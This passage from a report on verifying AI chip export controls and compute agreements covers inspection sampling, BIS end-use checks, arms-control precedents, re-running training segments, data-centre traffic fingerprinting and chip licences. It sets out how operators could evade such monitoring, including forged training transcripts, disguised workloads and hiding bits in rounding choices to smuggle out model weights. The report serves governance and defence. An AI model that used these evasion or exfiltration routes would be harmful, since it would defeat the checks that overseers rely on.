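| 1 per cent | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula assumes that the site is much larger than the sample. At a site of 10,000 chips with 10 false ones, 2,588 tests would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, because the inspectors never test the same chip twice.

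A sample of 299 chips works about as well for detecting whether 1 per cent are missing at a site of 100,000 chips as at one of 10,000. However, 1 per cent of the larger site is 1,000 chips, enough to train a capable model. To detect the same number of missing chips, an inspector needs a larger sample at a larger site.

False chips may also be grouped in replica servers. In that case, inspectors who open 38 servers and test all eight chips in each have tested 304 chips but sampled only 38 items, so their chance of finding a replica is only 1 − 0.99³⁸, or 32 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, they would have to open around 265 of the site's 1,250 servers.

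The inspectors must also be able to recognise a fake chip. If they miss half of the fakes they examine, a sample of 299 gives them a 78 per cent chance of finding one. They should choose the sample themselves after the operator submits its declaration, because an operator that knows which racks they will open can fill those racks with genuine chips.

### Chips that nobody declared

The inspectors draw their sample from the operator's list, so they cannot select a chip that is not on it. An operator might declare 10,000 genuine chips and keep 5,000 undeclared chips in another town. It would pass whether the inspectors tested 299 of the declared chips or all 10,000.

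Sales records can reveal chips that a company has not declared. If exporters sold the company 15,000 chips and it declares 10,000, inspectors can see the difference before they visit. This only works if someone has recorded every sale, including resales. Finding undeclared sites without such records is a separate problem that involves power use, satellite images and informants.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain no AI chips. Tracking is harder for the millions of AI chips that companies already own, because nobody has kept a central record of where they went.

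### The checks BIS makes now

BIS calls its own inspections end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an official finds out before export whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the buyer to see whether it has the goods there and is using them as agreed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before export. These figures cover everything the bureau controls, from machine tools to firearms, and the report does not specify how many of the checks concerned AI chips.

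Export control officers, whom BIS stations at US embassies and consulates, made about 88 per cent of the checks. Staff of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports, carry out some of the others. GAO, Congress's audit agency, warned in a report on firearms that BIS had given these staff no guidance and so could not be sure that they were qualified and impartial.

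The number of export control officers seems to have grown quickly. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) put it at 11 in July 2025. A year later, Kessler told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 in fiscal year 2027. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* describes the 40 extra posts as export control officers, so the existing 25 are probably export control officers too. It is less clear whether all 25 had taken up their posts.

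If 11 officers made 88 per cent of the checks in 2025, they averaged about 147 each, or almost three a week. An officer with that schedule has little time to open hundreds of servers.

Neither Kessler's testimony nor the annual report gives a number for South-East Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a regional office at the US embassy in Singapore that also covers Malaysia, and lists one export control officer as the contact. At the 2025 pace, one officer would make about 147 checks a year in the office's whole area, across all types of controlled goods.

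The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2024 BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification, or about one in 10,000. Most exports are ordinary goods that need no check, so the rate for sensitive goods must be higher, but the auditors did not calculate it.

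From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, BIS approved 642 of these verifications, and officers never carried out 23 of them. Those 23 covered goods worth $1.75 million, but BIS had the descriptions of the goods blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were chips. Another 76 stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases the result was unsatisfactory, but BIS staff had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list. BIS managers learned of the overdue checks only from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but objected that they had looked at only one part of its enforcement.

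BIS officers can't enter a foreign building without the consent of the host government. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits, and for years it delayed many of them. In October 2022 BIS set a deadline. If a government prevented a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder, and after another 60 days it could add the company to the Entity List. Auditors reported 62 verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 the year after. The threat of listing probably contributed to the increase, although China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during that time.

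The small number of visits limits detection more than the size of the samples does. Suppose BIS visits one site in ten each year and its sample gives it a 95 per cent chance of catching cheating at a site it visits. The overall chance of detection is then 9.5 per cent. A buyer with $10 million to gain and $100 million of future supply to lose would expect to lose only $9.5 million by cheating, so cheating would still be profitable. A larger sample with a 99 per cent chance of detection would raise the overall chance only to 9.9 per cent, while twice as many visits would raise it to 19 per cent.

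BIS is unlikely to manage that for every data centre, even with 65 officers. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread thin". Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to inspect data centres. No system yet provides for this. BIS would need the power to withdraw accreditation from an auditor that favours the companies paying it, as with the laboratories that test H200s.

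### Nuclear suppliers

The rules for nuclear exports are the closest model for chip licences, because they also make supply depend on inspections after delivery. India's nuclear test in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have, with some exceptions, sold reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. The members exempted India from this requirement in 2008, which shows that suppliers may relax a condition for a customer they want to keep.

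Inspections detected a false declaration in North Korea. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 after the Soviet Union made this a condition for supplying power reactors. When IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors took samples and found that it had done so several times. But detection did not stop the programme. North Korea refused further access and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

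The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Inspectors regularly checked the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq worked on weapons elsewhere, including in other buildings at the centre. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to inspections that only confirmed what Iraq had declared. Afterwards, the agency began to judge each country by a much wider range of information.

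BIS could apply the same whole-country condition to chips by refusing licences to any country that does not let inspectors see all its advanced AI chips, including those it bought from other sellers. It has taken a small step in this direction, and now considers a government's cooperation on enforcement when it reviews exports to five countries. Plutonium leaves traces that a laboratory can date years later, which is how inspectors exposed North Korea. No equivalent method exists for chips, because an empty server room may show no sign that it held a thousand H100s a month earlier.

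### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Before the pandemic, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) made about 240 routine visits a year to commercial chemical plants. They agree with each plant on what they may see, which protects its trade secrets. Similar agreements would suit data centres well, since an inspector can count chips and check their serial numbers without seeing any customer's data.

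The convention's main success is that its members destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023 while inspectors watched. The convention's most serious failure was in Syria. The Syrian government joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that it used sarin, a nerve agent, against the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

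Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country to look for undeclared weapons, and that country has no right to refuse. No government demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, even of a site in Syria.

Challenge inspections would also have to be faster for chips. The inspected country can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. It must record the vehicles that leave the site in the meantime, which gives some protection against the removal of heavy chemical equipment. But a chip is small enough to carry out in a rucksack, and 108 hours is long enough to fly a whole server to another continent.

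Chips also have more lawful uses than nerve agents. An inspector who finds sarin has found a weapon, but the same chips can train a model for medicine or for cyberattacks, and an inspector can't tell which by looking at them.

### Counting rules for missiles

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and the two countries notified each other when they moved one. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the covered warheads. Checking chips against a list and opening a sample would be a very similar process.

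The two countries carried out 328 inspections, which gave each regular evidence about the other's missiles. But the inspections depended on both governments' continued cooperation. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine. It suspended its participation in the treaty the following year.

The counting rules are the most useful part for chips. New START counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so inspectors did not have to determine how many were on board. A rule on chips could count every server of a given model as eight chips running at full speed, whether or not the owner was using them all. Such a rule is easy to check, but its count can be far from the actual figure, since a bomber may carry more than a dozen weapons and a server may stand idle.

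An older US–Soviet treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, also involved permanent inspectors. About 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Inspectors could watch the gate of a chip factory or a large data centre in the same way, but they would have to search people's bags as well as trucks.

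### The Uppsala proposal

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties in an analysis published through Uppsala University after a two-day research event in April 2026. They found that bilateral treaties used inspectors from the two countries 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation about 47 per cent of the time. Such organisations also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

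From this they propose a new organisation with a Global AI Monitoring Network. The network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit others when the data showed an anomaly or a government asked them to. For example, a sudden rise in power use at a site with few declared chips might lead to a visit.

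An anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally, and the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports them. An automatic inspection would also be less insulting to the host than one that followed an accusation.

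The proposal leaves open how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 data centres and 1 per cent of the innocent ones look suspicious in any week. That would trigger about ten inspections a week, or 520 a year, even if no one broke the rules. A higher threshold would reduce the number of inspections but let a careful cheat hide more. Governments that would rather not accuse an ally might also fight over the threshold, and a country could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

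The treaty data support the design less than they may seem to, because they record how often negotiators chose an arrangement, not how often it caught a violation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect hiring to be difficult. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap matters less for counting chips, which a trained technician can do, than for judging what the chips have computed.

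## Checking what chips have computed

Some conditions depend on what chips have computed, which a count of the chips in a data centre does not show. BIS's exemption for recommender systems covers chips that rank videos but not chips that train a language model, and several proposals for international agreements would ban training runs above a FLOP limit. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would be about half of what GPT-4's training took. An operator could help show that it had stayed below the limit by handing over its model weights, training data and customers' messages, but few companies would give these to a foreign government.

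*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined if it repeated all their work. Practical methods therefore check a small sample that the developer cannot predict.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Much of this work goes back to Shavit (2023). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* adapted proof of learning, an earlier technique in which a developer proves that it owns a model by showing the intermediate stages of its training.

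The scheme relies on commitments, which are digital fingerprints that identify a piece of data without revealing it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. If a developer gives the verifier the hash today and reveals the file next year, anyone can hash the file again to see whether it has changed.

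With Shavit's optional first step included, the scheme works like this:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the code, the order of the training data and the random seed (a number that determines the model's starting weights), and records their hashes.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights. At random moments, firmware on each chip also hashes the part of the model in the chip's memory.
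3. The developer then reports hashes of the training transcript, which consists of the code, data and checkpoints.
4. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips, reads the hashes they recorded, and asks for the transcript that explains each one.
5. The verifier picks some segments of training, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The developer loads the real data, code and weights for those segments into a computer cluster that both sides trust.
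6. The cluster checks these files against their hashes, repeats the training from the first checkpoint, and compares the result with the second. It tells the verifier only whether the segment passed.

The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, so the developer's secrets stay inside. The cluster can also calculate the training run's total compute from the transcript. For a model with 75 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, the total is 6 × 75 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit.

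The hashes on the chips keep the developer from submitting an honest transcript for a small model and not reporting a large one. If the verifier finds a hash from the large run, it won't match the small run's transcript. A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed. A company that adapts a downloaded model would then presumably need the original developer's transcript to show how much training the model had already received.

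### How many chips and segments to check

Only a snapshot taken after a run has passed the limit is incriminating, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit. Suppose the developer owns 100,000 chips about as fast as H100s. If it does the second 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, about 3,800 of the chips have to work on it at full speed. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one during the month. Each chip the verifier inspects then has about a 3.6 per cent chance of revealing the run. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, the verifier must inspect n chips, where

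1 − (1 − 0.036)ⁿ ≥ 0.9,

which comes to 63 chips a month, or about 770 a year. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the developer, because the verifier then has more months in which to find them. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor a worldwide stock of 10 million chips for runs of this size, fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021. The stock has since grown, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Monitoring that many would take roughly twice as many inspectors if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

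Re-running segments requires computing power rather than inspectors. If the developer divides its 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run into 10,000 segments and 1 per cent of them are false, a verifier that repeats 300 segments has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. The repeats use 3 per cent as much computation as the original run and take about eight days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s.

Since 2023, researchers have moved much of the evidence collection off the chip. Shavit's design needs special firmware on every chip, and many older chips lack the security features to support it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which four include checks by equipment outside the chip and three include re-running declared work. They leave open whether off-chip checks can cover every case.

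Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. The training data does not exist until the run is under way, so a developer cannot commit to it in advance. Shavit saw this problem but had no clear solution.

### How closely a re-run has to match

An honest re-run may not give exactly the same weights. Chips round the numbers they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these small differences grow as training continues. The verifier has to accept some error without accepting a false transcript.

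Choi and colleagues use a measure that compares the error with how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance between the re-run's final weights and the reported ones ÷ average distance that the weights moved in the two versions.

If the weights moved by 10 units in both versions and the final weights are 0.1 units apart, the error is 1 per cent. Dividing by the movement adjusts for segment length, since in longer segments the weights change more and rounding differences have more time to grow.

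A segment passes if its error is below a tolerance, ε. The verifier can set ε by repeating honest segments many times and choosing a value that nearly all of them stay below. If 1 per cent of honest segments exceed it, a check of 300 honest segments will produce about three false alarms. The verifier can then repeat the segments that failed. If the errors in the two runs were independent, an honest segment would fail both only once in 10,000 times. But the errors may not be independent. If the trusted cluster uses a different type of chip from the developer's, the same segment may fail every time, so Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip.

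A higher tolerance reduces false alarms but makes forgery easier. Researchers have forged transcripts by choosing convenient starting weights, or by designing training data that pushes the weights towards a chosen result. If the developer has to commit to the seed and the order of the data before training, it can't choose them afterwards to fit a forged transcript.

Exact re-runs would avoid the problem, and they seem feasible for finished models. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), the operator needs to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model between chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software.

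One critic of Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable component, or a routine software update, can prevent an exact match. The critic later conceded that this was less of a problem for finished models but maintained that training was much harder to check, because each step depends on the one before. Saved checkpoints partly solve this, since a verifier can start in the middle of a run, but they don't help if some part of the training software gives a different result each time.

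### Testing what a model has memorised

Choi and colleagues also developed a cheaper test that a verifier can apply to every segment. A model usually predicts data it has just trained on slightly better than similar data it has never seen. They measure this as

memorisation = average loss on unseen data − loss on the training example,

where loss is the model's prediction error. They tested the idea on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters. On average, memorisation of a segment's data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it, and then faded. The pattern was clearer in the larger Pythia model, and a tenth of the training data was enough to show it.

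An invented checkpoint should lack this peak. The test can also put an upper limit on the share of declared data that the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier measures how much memorisation of each example rises between two checkpoints, and finds the range that contains the 10 per cent of unseen examples with the lowest scores. If the developer had skipped all the declared data, about 10 per cent of it should fall in that range too. If only 2 per cent does, the developer skipped at most 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, of the data.

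Choi and colleagues' methods can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run. However, they assume that the verifier can see the data and the weights, and they have not been proven to stop every attack. The models in these tests were tiny by current standards. Secretly adding data would also increase the calculation used in training, which matters for a FLOP limit, but would probably leave the declared data's peaks in place. The verifier would therefore still have to re-run some segments.

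### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a device that hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator puts the matching traffic into a secure facility. Computers there re-run the customers' requests to check whether the declared model produced the recorded answers.

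The device makes a secret training run much less useful, though it does not detect the run as it happens. The operator cannot send the finished model out over the cables without explaining the traffic. This works only if the data centre has no other connection to the outside, such as a hidden cable or a radio transmitter. A visitor could also carry out a one-terabyte model on a pocket-sized drive. The design therefore depends on guards and inspections at the site.

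Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter divides the light in a fibre so that the operator sees exactly what the verifier receives and can check that it contains only hashes. The operator might hide messages in the technical labels on data packets or in the timing of the packets, so the device replaces the labels with random values that both sides helped to generate and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

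For a site with 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia makes) of the H100's generation, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hashes would fill 200 petabytes a year and the operator's copy of the traffic 1,260 petabytes. The disks for the traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. These estimates assume that the site sends each token in a separate package of about 200 bytes, each with its own hash. Putting several tokens in one package would sharply reduce both storage volumes. It would also protect customers' privacy, because a verifier with a hash for each token could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and find which one matched.

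With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if 0.1 per cent of the records are false. But the result depends heavily on how exact the re-runs are. When a re-run allows for rounding differences, the operator can choose between slightly different answers and use the choice to carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At a fully used site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden messages could carry

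200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact re-runs would prevent this. The operator could still send messages by faking hardware failures, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Smuggling out the same model at that rate would take millions of years.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, so further engineering can probably close the gap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months, and the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

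### A system for existing chips

Cankaya's draft combines such devices into a system that two rival states could fit to chips they already have. Nobody has built the system, but the targets are to install it in weeks or months and to keep its cost below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 per cent.

The re-runs would take place inside the operator's own data centre, in a sealed area with at least three small clusters. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each cluster repeats the calculation, and a result leaves the area only if all the clusters get the same answer. A cluster may use fast chips that nobody trusts, because a simple computer sends them the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so a rigged chip can't copy it.

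The verifier could still make its cluster fail on purpose, and each failure could leak one bit of secret information from the building. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed area. They let an operator prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, but at present they are very slow. In one published test, one A100, the H100's predecessor, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Even so, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of all requests broke the rules, however many the site had handled. A model 100 times as large would need roughly ten times as many GPUs for the same result.

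The verifier could also test whether a machine has room for a hidden job. It would fill the memory with random data, then request random pieces of it immediately. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds, so a delay could reveal that the data had been moved. Filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their drives takes hours, so the operator loses some computing time. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of telling one server's memory from another's over a network.

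The system works better for checking finished models than for checking training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve users on its own, so a device on its outside link can monitor every request and answer. A large training run spreads across many such groups, which constantly exchange data over much faster internal cables. Cankaya would start with finished models and rely on audits after training until methods for checking training are ready.

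Readers of the draft also worried about false alarms. The system would use AI programs to read the sampled messages and judge what each request was for, and these programs make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged one honest request in 1,000, a sample of 11,000 a day would produce 11 false alarms a day. A government that wanted to cheat could hide a few real violations among the false alarms and claim that they were errors too. This objection is less serious for a FLOP limit, because re-running a calculation doesn't require judging its purpose.

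### Telling training from heavy use

A verifier could avoid most re-runs if it could recognise training from the chips' power use and network traffic. Chips training a model together exchange updates after every step, so their power use and traffic tend to rise and fall in unison. Chips that serve users work in smaller groups, and their activity follows demand.

Training can create far more traffic between groups of chips than serving users does. For a model with 75 billion weights of two bytes each, a full set of updates takes up 150 gigabytes, and the groups have to exchange about this much at every training step unless they compress it. A chip that serves users at 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of packaging per token, sends out only 0.4 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart consider enforcing a rule by limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips, so that the groups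 can serve users but not train together. Such a limit would have little effect on honest operators that only serve users, but it would also stop legitimate training.

Cankaya's draft describes an experiment in which Hausenloy and Li had Anthropic's Claude model judge, from a machine's power use, activity, memory, clock speed and temperature, whether the machine was training a model or running one, and how large the model was. Cankaya gives no error rate, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method would work against an operator trying to cheat. Collecting these readings costs very little because data centres already monitor them. But the operator controls the sensors and could add useless calculations or dummy traffic to disguise the workload. A verifier would want its own meters and would still need re-runs to settle doubtful cases.

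Measuring the total amount of computation doesn't distinguish training from serving either. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter when serving a model, compared with six in training. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and serving 44 trillion tokens with the model would take the same amount. If each chip processed 2,000 tokens a second, 10,000 chips would do this in about 26 days.

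Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because most of the run may go to generating answers, which is the same calculation, and only a small part to updating the model's weights. Commitments help because training changes the weights, while serving customers does not. If re-runs show that the weights changed between Monday's answers and Tuesday's, the operator has to explain how.

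The operator could still do the updates on other chips and disguise the generated answers as customer traffic. It would then have to send new weights back into the monitored data centre, and the verifier could notice them when it re-ran later answers. The verifier would have better evidence if the operator had to register every model before using it.

Some chips also do work unrelated to AI models, such as climate simulations. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training and would exempt some chips from monitoring at first. The verifier then has to treat everything those chips could have computed as unexplained.

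### The compute balance

A verifier can limit what a hidden run could have used by subtracting the work it has checked from the work the chips could have done:

chips × speed × time − declared and checked work = unaccounted work.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the verifier examines a 90-day period. The operator declares the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run from the earlier example and says the chips served users for the rest of the time. Re-runs confirm both claims.

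| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Available at peak speed | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Declared training | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Serving users | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Unaccounted for | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |

The remainder is six times the limit even though the operator was honest. The chips ran well below their peak speed, especially when serving users, because they often waited for data from their own memory. The table uses assumed speeds of 40 per cent of the peak in training and 15 per cent when serving users. If the verifier assumes that no job could exceed 40 per cent, the available total falls to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the remainder to 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is still above the limit.

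Counting chip-days gives a tighter result. The site had 10,000 × 90 = 900,000 chip-days. If the declared jobs account for 855,000 of them, and re-runs confirm that the jobs needed that long, 45,000 are left. Even at peak speed, these could have supplied only

45,000 × 86,400 × 989.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

well below the limit. The verifier has to carry the remainder forward, because three such periods would allow 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a forbidden run that the operator had spread over nine months.

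This version assumes that a chip can't do a hidden job while it serves users. If serving them takes only 15 per cent of the chip's arithmetic speed, the operator might use the rest to run something else. Cankaya suggests simulating how much memory, data transfer and arithmetic the declared work needs, and comparing this with the hardware's capacity. A chip whose memory is already full has little room for a second model.

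The declared work may also include false records that the sample missed. If 3,000 random checks all succeed, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false. This limit applies to FLOP only if the verifier samples records in proportion to the computation they cover. Otherwise, one false record could hide a large job among thousands of short messages. At this site, 0.1 per cent of the peak total is 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, far less than the uncertainty about how efficiently the chips worked.

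An auditor of a cloud company can make a similar calculation from billing records, but the re-runs add evidence beyond what the operator wrote down. The balance still covers only the chips the verifier knows about.

### What existing hardware allows

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the calculations in each other's data centres. They think states could do so after five years of serious effort. They find agreements to share AI chips easier to verify today, if the state supplying the chips can tolerate the risk of misuse.

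These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power a capable model needs. They also assume that an agreement might have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies.

They describe two technical approaches. The first uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets a customer run a program without exposing its data to the chip's owner. The chip can also sign a statement of which code it ran, so it can produce the commitments itself. The second uses new network equipment to make commitments about traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues' device would.

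Both approaches need a neutral data centre that the states build, guard and inspect together. Provers would bring their real data there, and programs would check it against the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules. Neither side could read the other's data.

The first approach could start sooner because the chips already exist. But the owner of a chip has unlimited time to attack it, and Shavit notes that security experts generally expect such an attacker to succeed. Cankaya thinks rival states would not trust each other's chip suppliers. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. This would make tampering harder but wouldn't show what is inside an advanced chip. They suggest using both approaches at once, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

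Harack and colleagues estimate that equipment outside the chip could take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new mechanisms inside chips would take years. The shorter estimate seems optimistic for a worldwide system. About a year later, Cankaya and colleagues had a design and a simulation but no working device, although they were a small research team and the estimate was for a focused effort. Harack and colleagues also say that the cost and difficulty of the network approach at full scale are still unclear.

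Koopmanschap and Barten propose a cruder solution for chips that neither approach can check. The operator would switch them off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off.

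## Limits built into the chip

A chip with a built-in limit slows down or stops automatically when a condition fails, whereas inspections and re-runs produce evidence that someone must then act on. None of BIS's nine certifications for H200 exports requires such a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed international agreements, of which five would restrict the connections between chips, four would use kill switches and three would use expiring licences.

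### Licences that run out

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence that a chip maker could introduce through a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but not produce one.

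1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the signature, the chip's identity number, and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If everything is in order, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.
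5. If there is none, the chip refuses to calculate anything until it gets one.

Petrie would let the chip maker distribute the licences but not decide who gets them, because the maker has a conflict of interest. Other versions differ in what they measure and how they restrict the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a national regulator or treaty body set an allowance in FLOP. Ansari describes a design from the research institute RAND in which an unlicensed chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

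According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 already rejects firmware without a valid signature and can block a return to older versions. On that basis, Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and that chips could have the update within a year. Nobody seems to have demonstrated one publicly. The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor when the customer buys a licence. Nvidia also used software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some gaming chips in 2021, but within weeks it mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit on one model. A similar mistake in signed firmware could remove the limit from every chip that accepts that version.

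### A month's licence for 1,000 chips

Suppose a regulator licenses 1,000 H200s for 30 days. At about 1.83 billion cycles per second, each chip needs

30 × 86,400 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

At the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the licences permit at most

1,000 × 30 × 86,400 × 989.5 × 10¹² ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The meter also runs while a chip waits for data, so a training run at 40 per cent of peak speed would get only about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP from them. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take 97 days, and the owner would have to renew the licences three times to finish it.

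To renew, the owner sends the regulator the 1,000 identity numbers and any information the regulator requires about the chips' location and purpose. Before signing 1,000 new files, the regulator can require a signed statement from each chip that its last licence has been used up. Without this check, an owner that had saved twelve monthly licences could keep running the chips for a year after a refusal. If inspectors find that 50 chips are missing, the regulator can renew only the other 950, and the missing ones will stop within a month.

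Shorter licences would stop stolen chips sooner. They would also waste less, since a chip in this design loses the rest of its allowance whenever it is switched off. But the chip may have to burn a microscopic fuse to record each used licence, and Petrie expects existing chips to have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. His example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts about 6.3 days, so five years of continuous use would take 289 licences, not counting restarts.

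### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker who defeats the firmware's single check can use the chip freely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into the silicon. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as sending data left or right. For each renewal, the block generates a new random number, which the owner passes to the regulator. The block adds to its usage allowance when it receives a valid signature on that number.

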